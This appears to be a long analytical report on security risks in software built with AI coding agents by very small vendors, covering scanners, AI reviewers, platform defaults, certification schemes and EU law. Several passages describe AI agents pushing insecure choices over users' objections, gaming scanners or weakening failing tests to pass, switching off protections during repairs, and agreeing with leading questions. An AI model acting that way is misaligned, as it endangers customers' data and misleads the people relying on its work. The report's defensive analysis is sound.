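The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. The attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce's software. The 700 organisations had different networks, staff and defences, but this variety did not protect them because one supplier held a working key to each. Salesloft later said the intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June, months before anybody noticed.

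Salesloft had hundreds of employees, so this case is about access rather than vendor size. But a tiny vendor can also hold many customers' access keys, and a coding agent can now connect an application to a customer's email or calendar in a few minutes.

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a large yearly study of breaches. The 2025 edition found that 30% of breaches involved a third party, up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon counts a breach this way if the attacker came through a supplier's access, used a flaw in a supplier's software or broke into a hosting company, so many of the suppliers must be large. The study shows that attackers increasingly get in through suppliers, but it doesn't divide suppliers by size, so the number with fewer than ten staff is unknown.

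### Where variety protects

The lunch rota that one clinic made for itself is about as safe as Schneier hopes, because it is worth almost nothing to an attacker, gives no access to other systems, and any flaws it has are probably unique to it. A one-off program with valuable data is less safe. Variety protects it against attacks that depend on a detail of its code, but that protection weakens as the cost of searching for flaws falls. Variety doesn't protect it against leaked passwords or the kinds of mistakes that most AI-written programs share. The vendor with forty customers benefits least from variety, since an attacker can spend real money studying its code and still profit.

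This suggests that a single value of p for small makers is misleading. The invented table in the first section gave each remaining flaw in the new programs a 0.8% yearly chance of being exploited, slightly below the old 1%. Suppose four-fifths of the 20,000 remaining flaws are in small private tools and have a 0.3% chance, while the other fifth are in vendors' products or come from a shared cause and have a 3% chance. Attackers would then exploit 48 flaws a year in the private tools and 120 in the rest. The total of 168 is close to the table's 160, but more than 70% of the exploited flaws come from the riskier fifth.

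Those proportions are guesses. If AI drives down the cost of a search as fast as the AISI result implies, the 0.3% is the most worrying, because it applies to the most flaws. Raising it to 1% would add 112 exploited flaws a year, nearly as many as come from the vendors and the shared causes combined.

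## Automated checking, repair and safer building platforms

Vendors can search for flaws with the same models that make it easy for attackers to find them. They can use these models, or simpler tools, before the code exists, before a release, and while the program is in use. Acting early lowers d, the vulnerability density, and acting later lowers s, the share of flaws that stays unfixed.

### Instructions and templates

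The easiest measure is to add a paragraph of security requirements to the request. The paragraph Andročec tested listed specific protections, such as hashing passwords, keeping secrets out of the code and letting users act only on their own records. It cut scanner findings by about a third with both Claude Code and Codex, though scanners seldom detect a missing access check like the one on the calendar page. It also raised the median time to build an application from 180 to 350 seconds with Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds with Codex.

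Older models gained much less from being told to write secure code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a general instruction to follow good security practice cut the share of vulnerable answers from 64.8% to 60.8% across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model did 50 tasks, so the difference was ten answers out of 250. Andročec notes that in BaxBench a general reminder helped models that reason before they answer but not the others. Newer models and more specific wording could both explain his better result.

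Few people write security instructions for coding agents. These agents can read a standing file of instructions in each project, but *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a count of 2,303 such files in which only 14.8% had any security content.

A secure template needs less from the builder because the agent starts from a project that already has a working login and private storage. Agents also imitate the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents writing the same program next to secure applications and next to insecure ones, and every agent wrote less secure code next to the insecure ones. Compared with code written without an existing application nearby, code written next to insecure applications was 3.4% less secure on average, and code written next to secure ones was more secure. Warning the agents about the existing code reduced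 the copying but didn't stop it. Since the 3.4% effect is small, a template probably helps most by providing parts that the agent would otherwise have to write.

An agent can also ignore an instruction, or a user can argue it out of one. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes a video tool that a marketing employee at the consultancy Thoughtworks had vibe-coded. While a team was preparing the tool for wider use, the AI recommended making its file storage public, which could have exposed unreleased brand material. When the team objected, the AI replied that every company does this. It offered a private alternative only after the team firmly refused, which the partner who made the calendar page would not have known to do. Koul and colleagues keep written security rules but back them with automatic checks that can stop a release.

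### Scanners and AI reviewers before a release

The better scanners follow data through a program from a *source*, where user input enters, to a *sink*, an operation that is dangerous with untrusted input, such as a database command. If nothing along the way makes the input safe, the scanner reports the path. An AI reviewer works more like a human reviewer, opening files, following a request from one to the next and describing how somebody could abuse what it finds.

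Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, ran both kinds of tool on 20 open-source web applications with 108 known flaws, all of which they had shown to be exploitable. A tool got credit for finding a flaw only if the location it reported was within two lines of the correct one.

| Tool | Known flaws found, of 108 | Total reports |
|---|---|---|
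| Snyk Code (scanner) | 89 | 425 |
| Claude Code's security review, Opus 5 | 85 | 114 |
| Claude Code's security review, Sonnet 5 | 73 | 98 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 |
| Snyk Code and Opus 5 together | 101 | 539 |

All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells the scanner at the top of the table, and they planted some of the flaws with an AI assistant. The gap between the scanner and Opus 5 is small enough to be chance, but they found different kinds of flaws. The scanner did better on flaws within a single file. It found none of the three flaws that let one user reach another's records or change fields that should be off limits, while Opus 5 found all three. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the calendar page has this kind of flaw, so the booking firm would want the AI reviewer.

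Using both tools would give the booking firm about 27 reports to check, five of them known flaws. At 15 minutes a report, checking them would take most of a working day for the only partner who can do it. The other 22 are not all false alarms. Most of the scanner's extra reports concern matters that the test didn't score, such as passwords written into the code, and many could be real. Among reports of the types of flaw in the test, 69% of the scanner's and 81% of Opus 5's matched a known flaw.

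Tools miss some flaws because of their instructions, not the model. Claude Code's review command tells the model to leave out one type of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. Of the 20 flaws of those types, Opus 5 found 9 with the standard command and 16 with a plain request to audit the code. A vendor who gets a clean result from the command would have no reason to suspect that its instructions may have kept flaws out of the report.

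Within Codex Security, the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna but matched 11 fewer flaws. This was largely because Sol often identified the right function but pointed to a line too far above the dangerous one.

The AI reviews themselves are cheap. Tal and colleagues spent $178 on 39 additional reviews with Opus 5, or about $4.60 per application, excluding two attempts of unknown cost. At that price, a weekly review would cost the booking firm about $240 a year, or 0.5% of its invented income of $48,000. These reviews aren't equivalent to the thorough $30,000 outside review that the firm could not afford, but at this price it has much less excuse for doing nothing.

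An independent test found a lower success rate. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), who both work at Airbnb, used flaws that researchers and staff had found in the company's own software. One AI agent reviewed the code without knowing that it had a flaw, and a second judged whether the first agent's findings would have dealt with the real flaw. When given the change that introduced the flaw, the best model, GPT-5.5, caught 57% of 40 flaws. When given the whole project as it was just before the repair, Sonnet 4.6 caught 69% of 49 flaws.

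These are real flaws that had already reached Airbnb's code, so catching more than half of them is a good result. The 57% may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers improved its instructions by studying its failures and worry that the new instructions fit these cases too closely. They also left out flaws that took two changes to create, such as when one change adds faulty code behind a switch and another turns the switch on. A reviewer that sees one change at a time would presumably struggle to catch those.

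Scanners look weaker when people check their results by hand. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), researchers inspected AI-written programs for one intended flaw each and found it in 39% of them. The scanner CodeQL passed 80% of the programs as secure. Semgrep passed 60%, close to the 61% without the intended flaw, but it often missed that flaw and reported something else.

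A vendor can set any of these tools to *block a release*, so that a change with an unresolved finding can't go live. This works well for the programmer, who can judge whether a finding is real. The partner who cannot program would probably paste the message into his agent and ask it to make the check pass. The agent may then fix the flaw, or only rearrange the code until the scanner no longer detects it.

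### Automatic repair

Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, built a pipeline that handles both finding and fixing:

1. A model writes a short Python program.
2. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, check it while the same model reviews it separately.
3. The pipeline adds background to the model's findings, including examples of real attacks and advice on safe code.
4. The model rewrites the program.
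5. The scanners check it again.

The test used 26 prompts from a public collection designed to provoke nine types of flaw, and four Claude models ran each prompt ten times. Scanner findings fell by 42% when the model received only its own findings, and by 57% when it also received the scanners' findings. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the same scanners supplied the hints and measured the results. Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, and its own review cut findings by only 9%.

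Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new type of scanner finding, depending on the model and set-up. Nobody tested whether the repaired programs still worked. A model can remove a flaw from a patient search by removing the search, and the scan would count that as a success. The share of correct repairs is therefore unknown, but must be lower than the scanner results suggest. A vendor that lets an agent repair its live product needs to test that strangers are refused access and that the clinic can still book patients.

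### Programs already in use

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the British Government Cyber Coordination Centre, gives the best account of costs for code already in use. It describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine organisations ran leading models on the government's public code. One team used a chain of six agents, each of which checked and challenged the previous agent's work, and a person then checked every result. Another team ran ordinary scanners first and gave the output to a model as leads. The model read the source code, tried to combine small findings into a complete attack, and then tested whether each was plausible.

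The teams made 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff costs. Some of the findings concerned problems that other protections already covered. One serious weakness let a stranger run commands on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed change. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one.

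Nine government organisations had people to fix the vulnerabilities. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre includes "Finding isn't the same as fixing" in its list of lessons. According to Digital Watch, the NCSC had similarly warned in May 2026 that looking for vulnerabilities with AI could make an organisation less secure if it had no process for ranking and fixing them.

Finding more flaws alone helps little. In the four-step calculation for the receptionist's flaw, half of all flaws stayed open, and raising only the first step from 84% to 95% still leaves 44% open.

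The NCSC also thinks that most organisations would gain more from fixing known flaws than from looking for new ones. Of about 400 flaws that CISA listed as newly exploited in 2025, only about 40 were unknown to the maker when attackers first used them. The NCSC's advice suits the booking firm's packages, which authors and scanners check for flaws, but it suits the calendar page poorly because nobody else will ever look for its flaws and publish a warning.

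The packages will need more attention soon. In NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argues that AI lets skilled people exploit decades of neglected technical problems at scale. Computer Weekly reported that he expects a "forced correction" in every type of software, including open source and hosted services. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, he advises dealing with internet-facing systems first, automating updates where possible, preparing to patch more often, and accepting that some old systems may no longer be worth keeping.

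If each of the booking system's 210 packages publishes a security fix every two years, that makes about two fixes a week, or six if AI triples the rate. A partner who also answers the phone won't read six notices a week, so automatic updates are the only realistic answer. They should still wait a day or so before installing a new release, because they can also install hijacked packages.

### What the NCSC asked of toolmakers

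In March 2026, the NCSC set out what it wanted from AI coding tools and the services around them. Infosecurity Magazine gives the fullest list:

- Models should write secure code without being asked.
- Toolmakers should be able to prove where a model came from, so that buyers can trust that nobody has hidden a back door in its code.
- AI should review all code, including code that people wrote.
- Fixed rules should limit what a program can do even if an attacker takes it over.
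- Hosting platforms should protect data from bad code.
- AI should do the chores that developers skip, such as documentation, tests and threat assessments.

Fixed rules are the least familiar item on Dave Chismon's list. One of his examples is a list of the web addresses a program may contact, which AI could keep up to date. The booking system needs to reach little besides its database and text-message service. If the host enforced such a list, a malicious package could still read the firm's passwords but couldn't send them to an unlisted address. This would work even if no human or AI noticed that the package was malicious.

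The agency presents the list as a starting point. "No one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce", it wrote, as quoted by The Record. Chismon can imagine AI-written programs that run under tighter restrictions than today's best commercial products. The most valuable items for tiny vendors are those that work without the vendor's involvement, and these depend mostly on the companies that make models and run building platforms.

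### A locked database or a warning

The flaw behind CVE-2025-48757 shows how much a platform's default settings matter. Suppose the partner who cannot program asks for a table of appointments. On a platform that relies on warnings, the new table is open by default. The calendar page works at once, and the platform's control panel shows a notice that anyone can read the table. He doesn't understand the notice and the page works, so he closes the notice.

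On a platform that denies access by default, a table of clinic appointments returns no rows until a rule allows it. The vendor sees an empty calendar page and reports the problem to his AI agent, which writes a rule that lets each clinic see the rows with its own number. The appointments then appear. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, works this way once a table's owner turns on row-level security.

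With the second design, a security mistake makes the program visibly fail. Vibe coders check their programs by running them, so they will notice an empty page but not a database table left open to outsiders.

The default fails if the agent fixes the empty page with a rule that lets everyone read everything. This is a realistic worry, because Deng and colleagues traced about one flaw in seven to a repair that switched off a protection. A platform can't ban such rules, since a restaurant's menu should be public. Before each release, it could create two test clinics, log in as one, and block the release if that login can read the other's appointments.

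The main platforms seem to leave much of this to the customer, judging by Lovable's response to Palmer's report and several platforms' responses to Red Access. Symbiotic Security's 2026 scan still found some open tables, so some platforms either allowed tables without access rules or accepted rules that let everyone in.

### One change for thousands of vendors

A platform can prevent a common security mistake across many vendors by changing a default. If 10,000 vendors build on one platform and 10% of them leave a database table open, as in Palmer's scan, then 1,000 vendors have the problem. Advice solves it only if all 1,000 hear it, understand it and act on it. A changed default applies to every new project from the day of release, even if the developer has never heard of database rules. It also adds nothing to the cost per customer, which made security so expensive for the booking firm.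 Existing projects are harder to fix, because locking an open table may break a page that a clinic is using.

Better defaults help vendors already on a platform, who bear the risk of an attack on it whether the defaults are good or bad. The argument against moving more vendors onto such platforms is that thousands would then depend on a few companies. Suppose a good platform lowers each vendor's yearly chance of a break-in from 5% to 3%, which prevents 200 break-ins a year among 10,000 vendors. One attack on the platform that reached all 10,000 would cancel fifty years of that benefit. The flaw in Lovable's own programming interface suggests that such an attack is plausible.

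The other objection, that AI checkers miss what AI writers miss, is only partly true. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents that reviewed their own faulty programs found the flaw 69.9% of the time, so a review is worth running even with the same model. The remaining 30% of flaws would reach the customer if nobody else checked. Leading questions such as "this is safe, isn't it?" could make the review less reliable, since models tend to agree with the user. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) recommends neutral questions and says not to treat an AI's agreement as proof that code is secure.

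Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than adding a different kind of tool. In the Snyk test, the best pair of AI reviewers found 89 flaws, four more than Opus 5 found alone, while adding the scanner to Opus 5 brought 16 more. This comparison slightly understates the second AI's contribution, because it often lost credit for naming the wrong line. Still, the scanner and Opus 5 tended to miss some of the same flaws. The scanner missed 19 and Opus 5 missed 23, including seven that both missed. If their misses were unrelated, that overlap would have been about four.

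Cross-site scripting is the clearest weakness that AI models and scanners share. Models usually fail Veracode's tests for it, and scanners often miss it. *SecDrift* (2026) manually checked AI-written programs for six types of flaw for which two scanners had reported nothing, with 15 programs per type. It found 24 vulnerable programs, including 14 of the 15 checked for cross-site scripting. This sample overstates how often scanners fail in general, because it covers only flaw types they had not reported. In the Snyk test, no tool found more than four of the seven cross-site scripting flaws that spanned multiple files.

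A platform would do better to remove the opportunity for cross-site scripting than to add another checker. Popular tools for building web pages, such as React, already display user input as plain text unless the programmer calls a function that skips this protection. At least four of the seven cross-site scripting flaws in the React and Angular applications from the Snyk test involved such functions. A platform can refuse to publish pages that call them, and finding the calls takes little more than a text search.

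## Certification and audits for very small vendors

A clinic manager can't tell whether the booking firm runs any of these checks, because a tested login page looks the same as an untested one. The manager can ask for a document instead. An *attestation* is a vendor's own signed statement that it follows stated security practices, and a *certification* is a statement by an outside assessor that a firm, process or product meets a standard. (Accountants also call an auditor's opinion an attestation, which causes some confusion.)

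Some schemes combine self-assessment with outside review. For the basic level of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, a firm answers questions about its own security, someone at board level signs the answers, and an outside body reviews them and issues a certificate. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's computers.

### Computers, procedures and products

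Cyber Essentials covers the firm's own computers and requires firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, control over user accounts and protection against malware. According to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, the forerunner of the NCSC chose these five controls after studying attacks on several large organisations and judging that at least one of the five would have stopped each attack.

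SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover a vendor's procedures. American business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm checks evidence that the vendor follows the procedures it describes. A Type II report covers a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard under which a vendor lists its security risks, decides how to handle each one and has an outside body audit the arrangements.

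A penetration test examines the product itself. So do a few formal schemes such as Common Criteria, in which laboratories evaluate security products, mostly for governments.

The booking firm could pass the first two kinds of assessment and still ship a broken login. Suppose its sign-in page accepts any password, like one of the applications that Deng and colleagues audited. The partners' laptops are up to date and have firewalls, so the firm gets its Cyber Essentials certificate. Its written procedure requires each partner to approve the other's changes. A SOC 2 auditor picks 25 changes and finds that all were approved, including the sign-in page, which the non-programmer approved. The certificate and the SOC 2 report are both accurate, but a penetration tester would probably find the flaw within an hour.

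NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) puts commercial web applications in scope by default but excludes "bespoke and custom components of web applications" and refers developers to a separate code of practice. A clinic that replaces a commercial web product with one it built itself therefore moves that software outside its certificate, although the hosting service stays in scope.

Passing one kind of assessment is also weak evidence that an organisation would pass another. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the British government, surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

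### How unseen quality drives out careful sellers

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain why buyers need some signal of quality. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and the price falls again. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied this to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Buyers can't check a vendor's claim that its product is more secure, so they won't pay extra for security.

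Suppose four firms sell similar booking systems to equal numbers of clinics. Apart from security, a system costs $80 per clinic per month to provide and is worth $80 to the clinic. The firms also spend $0, $20, $40 and $60 per clinic per month on security, and each dollar saves the clinic $1.50 in expected harm. The clinics know the average spending but not which firm spends what, so they will pay $80 plus one and a half times the average.

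| Monthly security spending of the firms still selling | Average | What clinics will pay | Cost to the most careful firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $20, $40, $60 | $30 | $125 | $140 |
| $0, $20, $40 | $20 | $110 | $120 |
| $0, $20 | $10 | $95 | $100 |
| $0 | $0 | $80 | $80 |

The most careful firm loses money in each of the first three rows, so it leaves the market or, more realistically, cuts its security spending. Only the firm that spends nothing on security is left. The clinics lose too, because they would have paid up to $170 for the system that cost $140.

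Real markets don't collapse this neatly, because clinics talk to each other and a vendor with a good reputation can charge more. But vendors' reputations for security adjust slowly, because a flaw can go unnoticed for years.

A certificate can fix the problem if careless firms can't get it, or if it costs them much more than it costs careful ones. If it cost the most careful firm $10 per clinic per month, that firm could charge $160, and both it and the clinics would gain. If any firm can buy the certificate for the same $10, clinics can't use it to tell careful firms from careless ones.

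### Does Cyber Essentials work?

The most quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials is a comparison of insurance claims. Certified organisations can get free insurance with the certificate, and the NCSC's 2023 annual review reported that they made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. In September 2024, IASME, the company that runs the scheme, put the figure at 92% in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). A minister then cited the 92% figure as proof that the scheme works, in a speech the UK government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

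The 92% figure comes from the insurer that provides the free cover, and it is weak evidence that certification itself reduces claims. Firms choose whether to apply, and those that do are probably already more careful. Suppose every certified firm is careful and 80% of uncertified firms are careless. If careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 15%, uncertified firms claim in 12.2% of years on average, so certified firms make 92% fewer claims even if certification has no effect.

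That example needs a fifteenfold gap between careful and careless firms, so selection probably explains much but not all of the 92%. Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation could not settle how much, because it compared 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never had a certificate but couldn't match the two groups on other characteristics. The holders thought they would have put most of the controls in place anyway, rating the likelihood between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for each of the five. Pye Tait Consulting notes that they may have overstated this.

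There is better evidence that the controls themselves stop attacks. The evaluation cites a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, in which the controls dealt with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities fully and another 29% partly. None of this measures flaws in the software a firm sells, and only about 12% of certificates go to IT companies.

The evidence is weaker for a clinic choosing a supplier. The minister said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. But in the survey, only 8% of those using the scheme to manage supplier risk had noticed a fall in incidents, 35% had not, and the rest couldn't tell.

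By 2023, 30.8% of large British companies had a Cyber Essentials certificate, but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff did. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, though nearly three-quarters of the basic ones were renewals. Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses.

Customers may not be asking for the certificate either. According to Muncaster, the government said that no organisation sought one that year because a customer had asked. This is hard to reconcile with Pye Tait Consulting's 2023 survey, in which 35% of holders said they first got certified mainly for government contracts. If the newer claim is even roughly right, the certificate does little to reward careful vendors.

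### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their handling of personal information. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* gives the rates as 5.4% for sites with the seal and 2.5% for those without, from a list of more than 500,000 popular sites. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

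Edelman (2006) argues that website trust seals suffer from a lemons problem, because a well-known shop gains little from a seal when customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. Certifiers also earn money for each seal they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away. Anderson made a similar complaint about Common Criteria in 2001. The vendor pays for the evaluation, so it can choose the laboratory that will evaluate its product most leniently.

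TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Part of the disagreement is over what the seal certified. TRUSTe checked whether a site told users how it would use their data and gave them a choice, whereas Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tests websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. A site can have an honest privacy policy and still offer harmful downloads, just as the booking firm can manage its laptops well and still have a broken login.

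Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His result is also about websites from nearly twenty years ago, and almost 95% of the sites with the seal were fine. It still shows that a certificate can attract the sellers it should exclude.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, promised fast certification with the help of AI. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's customers, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence. Two audit firms then allegedly signed the reports. DeepDelver says these firms handled more than 99% of the customers in the previous six months.

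According to the post, a customer could publish a page listing its security measures before doing any work. DeepDelver's page listed a penetration test that never happened. Making the standard policies accurate would have taken a week, so the company adopted them unchanged. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says the allegations draw on 494 leaked SOC 2 reports.

Delve denies all this. Its chief executive called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Inc. names Lovable among the customers moving to a rival, but Infinity Compliance reports Lovable's statement that it is not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left.

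DeepDelver says Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, the tester would earn $30 an hour, so the price alone should have raised questions. The buyer signed anyway because it wanted the document quickly and well-known companies appeared to be customers.

If the allegations are true, the lemons problem now applies to auditors too, because a clinic can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one any better than it can tell vendors apart. The vendor may not care much about the difference either, because, as the trade site ComplianceHub.Wiki points out, the company that buys a report isn't always the one that suffers if it is wrong. That may be changing, since IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies which relied on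 flawed certificates may be liable themselves.

### Price and time for two partners

These are recent prices, before tax, for a firm with fewer than ten staff.

| Scheme | What it covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | The firm's computers, from its own answers | £320 a year, or £80 with a discount |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | The firm's computers, with testing | £1,350 a year, or £1,800 with the basic certificate |
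| IASME Cyber Assurance, level 1 | The firm's procedures | From £320 |
| ISO 27001 | The firm's procedures | From about £6,000 |
| SOC 2 | The firm's procedures | About $5,000 to $15,000 |

The full Cyber Essentials prices come from Forensic Control (2026), which issues the certificates. The discount comes from DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026), which announced it on 3 November. ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified* gives the next two prices and says some industries accept an audited version of Cyber Assurance from small companies in place of ISO 27001. The SOC 2 range is the least reliable. It runs from the price ComplianceHub.Wiki reports for a package from the compliance company Vanta, which may not include the auditor's fee, to Delve's first offer.

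Cyber Essentials costs the booking firm £80, about as much as one clinic pays it in a month. Certification takes little time if the firm's computers already meet the requirements. Cybertec Security's *How Much Does Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus Cost?* says certifiers can often issue the certificate within 24 hours of the assessment.

A $5,000 SOC 2 report would use up a tenth of the firm's $48,000 income and would have to bring in five new clinics to pay for itself within a year. Asadi and colleagues found in Denmark that small clients rarely ask for such documents. The audit also takes time. Delve's sales pitch was that it needed 10 hours where other companies needed hundreds. Most of those hours would come from the programmer, who would otherwise spend them on the product, so for a vendor this small the audit could make the software worse.

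### Yearly audits and daily changes

An assessment covers a firm or product on a single day or over the preceding months. Suppose the booking firm makes five changes every working day, or about 1,250 a year, and one change in a thousand introduces a serious flaw. A penetration tester finds no flaws on 1 January. The chance that a new serious flaw has gone live is 10% by the end of January, 46% by the end of June and 71% by the end of the year, when the clinic still has the clean report from January.

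The best argument for auditing procedures is that the findings stay useful longer than test results. If the programmer really does read every change, a SOC 2 report from January is still useful in December. But this assumes that the procedure keeps working when output rises, which it did not at the company He and colleagues studied. When an agent writes fifty changes a day, the programmer may not have time to review them properly, even if the written rule stays the same.

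Cyber Essentials is least affected by this problem because it requires habits, such as installing updates promptly, and a firm's laptops change much more slowly than its code.

### The end of the uniform American attestation

The US government tried the cheaper option of asking vendors to vouch for themselves. A September 2022 memorandum told federal agencies to collect signed statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a common form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

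On 23 January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the requirement. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now sets its own requirements based on its risks. Agencies may still use the form, and may write contracts that let them ask for a list of a product's components.

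Steve Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, however, that his group worried more about the form covering only some of the recommended practices than about its burden. The group did not find the form especially burdensome because a firm with a mature security programme already produces the evidence. That is true of large companies, but the booking firm has no such programme, so it would have to build one or sign something untrue.

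The change could still leave tiny vendors worse off. A firm that sells to three agencies used to complete one form and may now get three different questionnaires, just as the Danish software makers already get different ones from their large clients. But few firms as small as the booking firm sell to the American government, so the direct effect on tiny vendors is probably small.

### Certifying the platform

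Certifying a platform that vendors use to build software would spread the cost of one audit across all its customers. With 10,000 vendors, a $500,000 annual audit would cost each one $50 a year, and the vendors wouldn't have to do anything. No such scheme seems to exist yet.

However, an ordinary certificate for the platform would miss most of the flaws, because it would cover the platform company's laptops and procedures rather than the applications. The NCSC's rules for Cyber Essentials similarly make the provider of a hosting platform mainly responsible for firewalls and malware protection, but make the customer responsible for controlling user accounts on every type of cloud service. Broken access control would likewise fall outside the platform's certificate.

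A useful platform certificate would have to test the applications the platform produces. Each month, an assessor could request 100 applications, wording the prompts as someone who can't program would, and check whether one user of an application can read another user's records. Publishing the score would let builders compare platforms, which nobody can do reliably today. The assessor would need to keep the prompts secret, or the platforms would tune their agents to them.

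### Evidence from every release

Vendors that change their software daily could also collect security evidence daily. Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* argues for "continuous evidence rather than point-in-time attestations", built into the tools developers already use. Sonatype sells such tools, but the idea makes sense. For example, the booking firm could automatically test its access rules with each release and post the result where the forty clinics can see it.

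Audit evidence has to come from a system the vendor can't edit. DeepDelver complained that most of Delve's supposedly automatic connections were only places to upload screenshots. An AI agent told to get a release out might weaken a failing test, so the host, not the vendor, should run the test. The results would still cover only the flaws that someone thought to test for.

### App-store review

Apple and Google review apps before publishing them in their stores, so they already act as a kind of certifier for very small publishers, who pay almost nothing for it. They can also remove an app later, which a SOC 2 auditor can't do.

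App store review is poorly suited to finding the flaws that matter most here. Reviewers see the app that runs on the phone, but access checks are usually missing on the server, which the store does not inspect. Apple's store also received about 2,600 new apps a day in early 2026, plus updates to existing ones, which leaves reviewers little time to try attacking each one. Web applications such as the booking system never go through a store.

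### A light scheme for tiny vendors

Britain's closest equivalent to a certification scheme for software vendors is the government's Software Security Code of Practice, which is voluntary, unlike the EU's mandatory conformity assessment. SecurityWeek's *New UK Framework Pressures Vendors on SBOMs, Patching and Default MFA* lists 14 principles covering design, the security of build systems, updates and what vendors tell their customers. A vendor can fill in a self-assessment and show it to customers. Deloitte's *Secure by design* reported that the government was also developing a certificate on the same basis.

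Larger companies are promoting software security through the UK government's Software Security Ambassadors Scheme, under which software suppliers promise to publish a self-assessment or an outside verification within a year. DCMS announced 14 new ambassadors in November 2026, including Thales and Capgemini.

For the booking firm, a self-assessment against 14 principles has the same weakness as the American form. A careless vendor can tick the boxes as easily as a careful one, perhaps more easily, because it doesn't know what it is missing. A short test of the product would distinguish them better, and the calendar page would fail it in the first few minutes. An assessor could check whether one clinic can see another's patients, try a wrong password, and send a report to the published security address to see whether anyone replies.

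If such a test cost the same as Cyber Essentials Plus, £1,350, the booking firm would pay about £34 a year per clinic. But £1,350 is still a lot for a vendor with five customers, and the test would need repeating whenever the login or the access rules changed. The government already offers free Cyber Essentials certificates to small suppliers referred by the more than 230 companies that have signed its Cyber Resilience Pledge, and it could fund product tests in the same way. A certifier paid by the government or by large customers would also have less reason than TRUSTe to approve vendors.

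## Legal duties, liability and insurance

Few firms as small as the booking firm have a security certificate, because they aren't required to get one. The European Union has made security a legal condition of selling digital products. Its Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers most software and hardware that connects to a device or network, and it also applies to sellers based outside the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

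Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, firms have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page shows no postponement. In July 2026 the Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance, which the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects regulators to follow.

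### The manufacturer's duties

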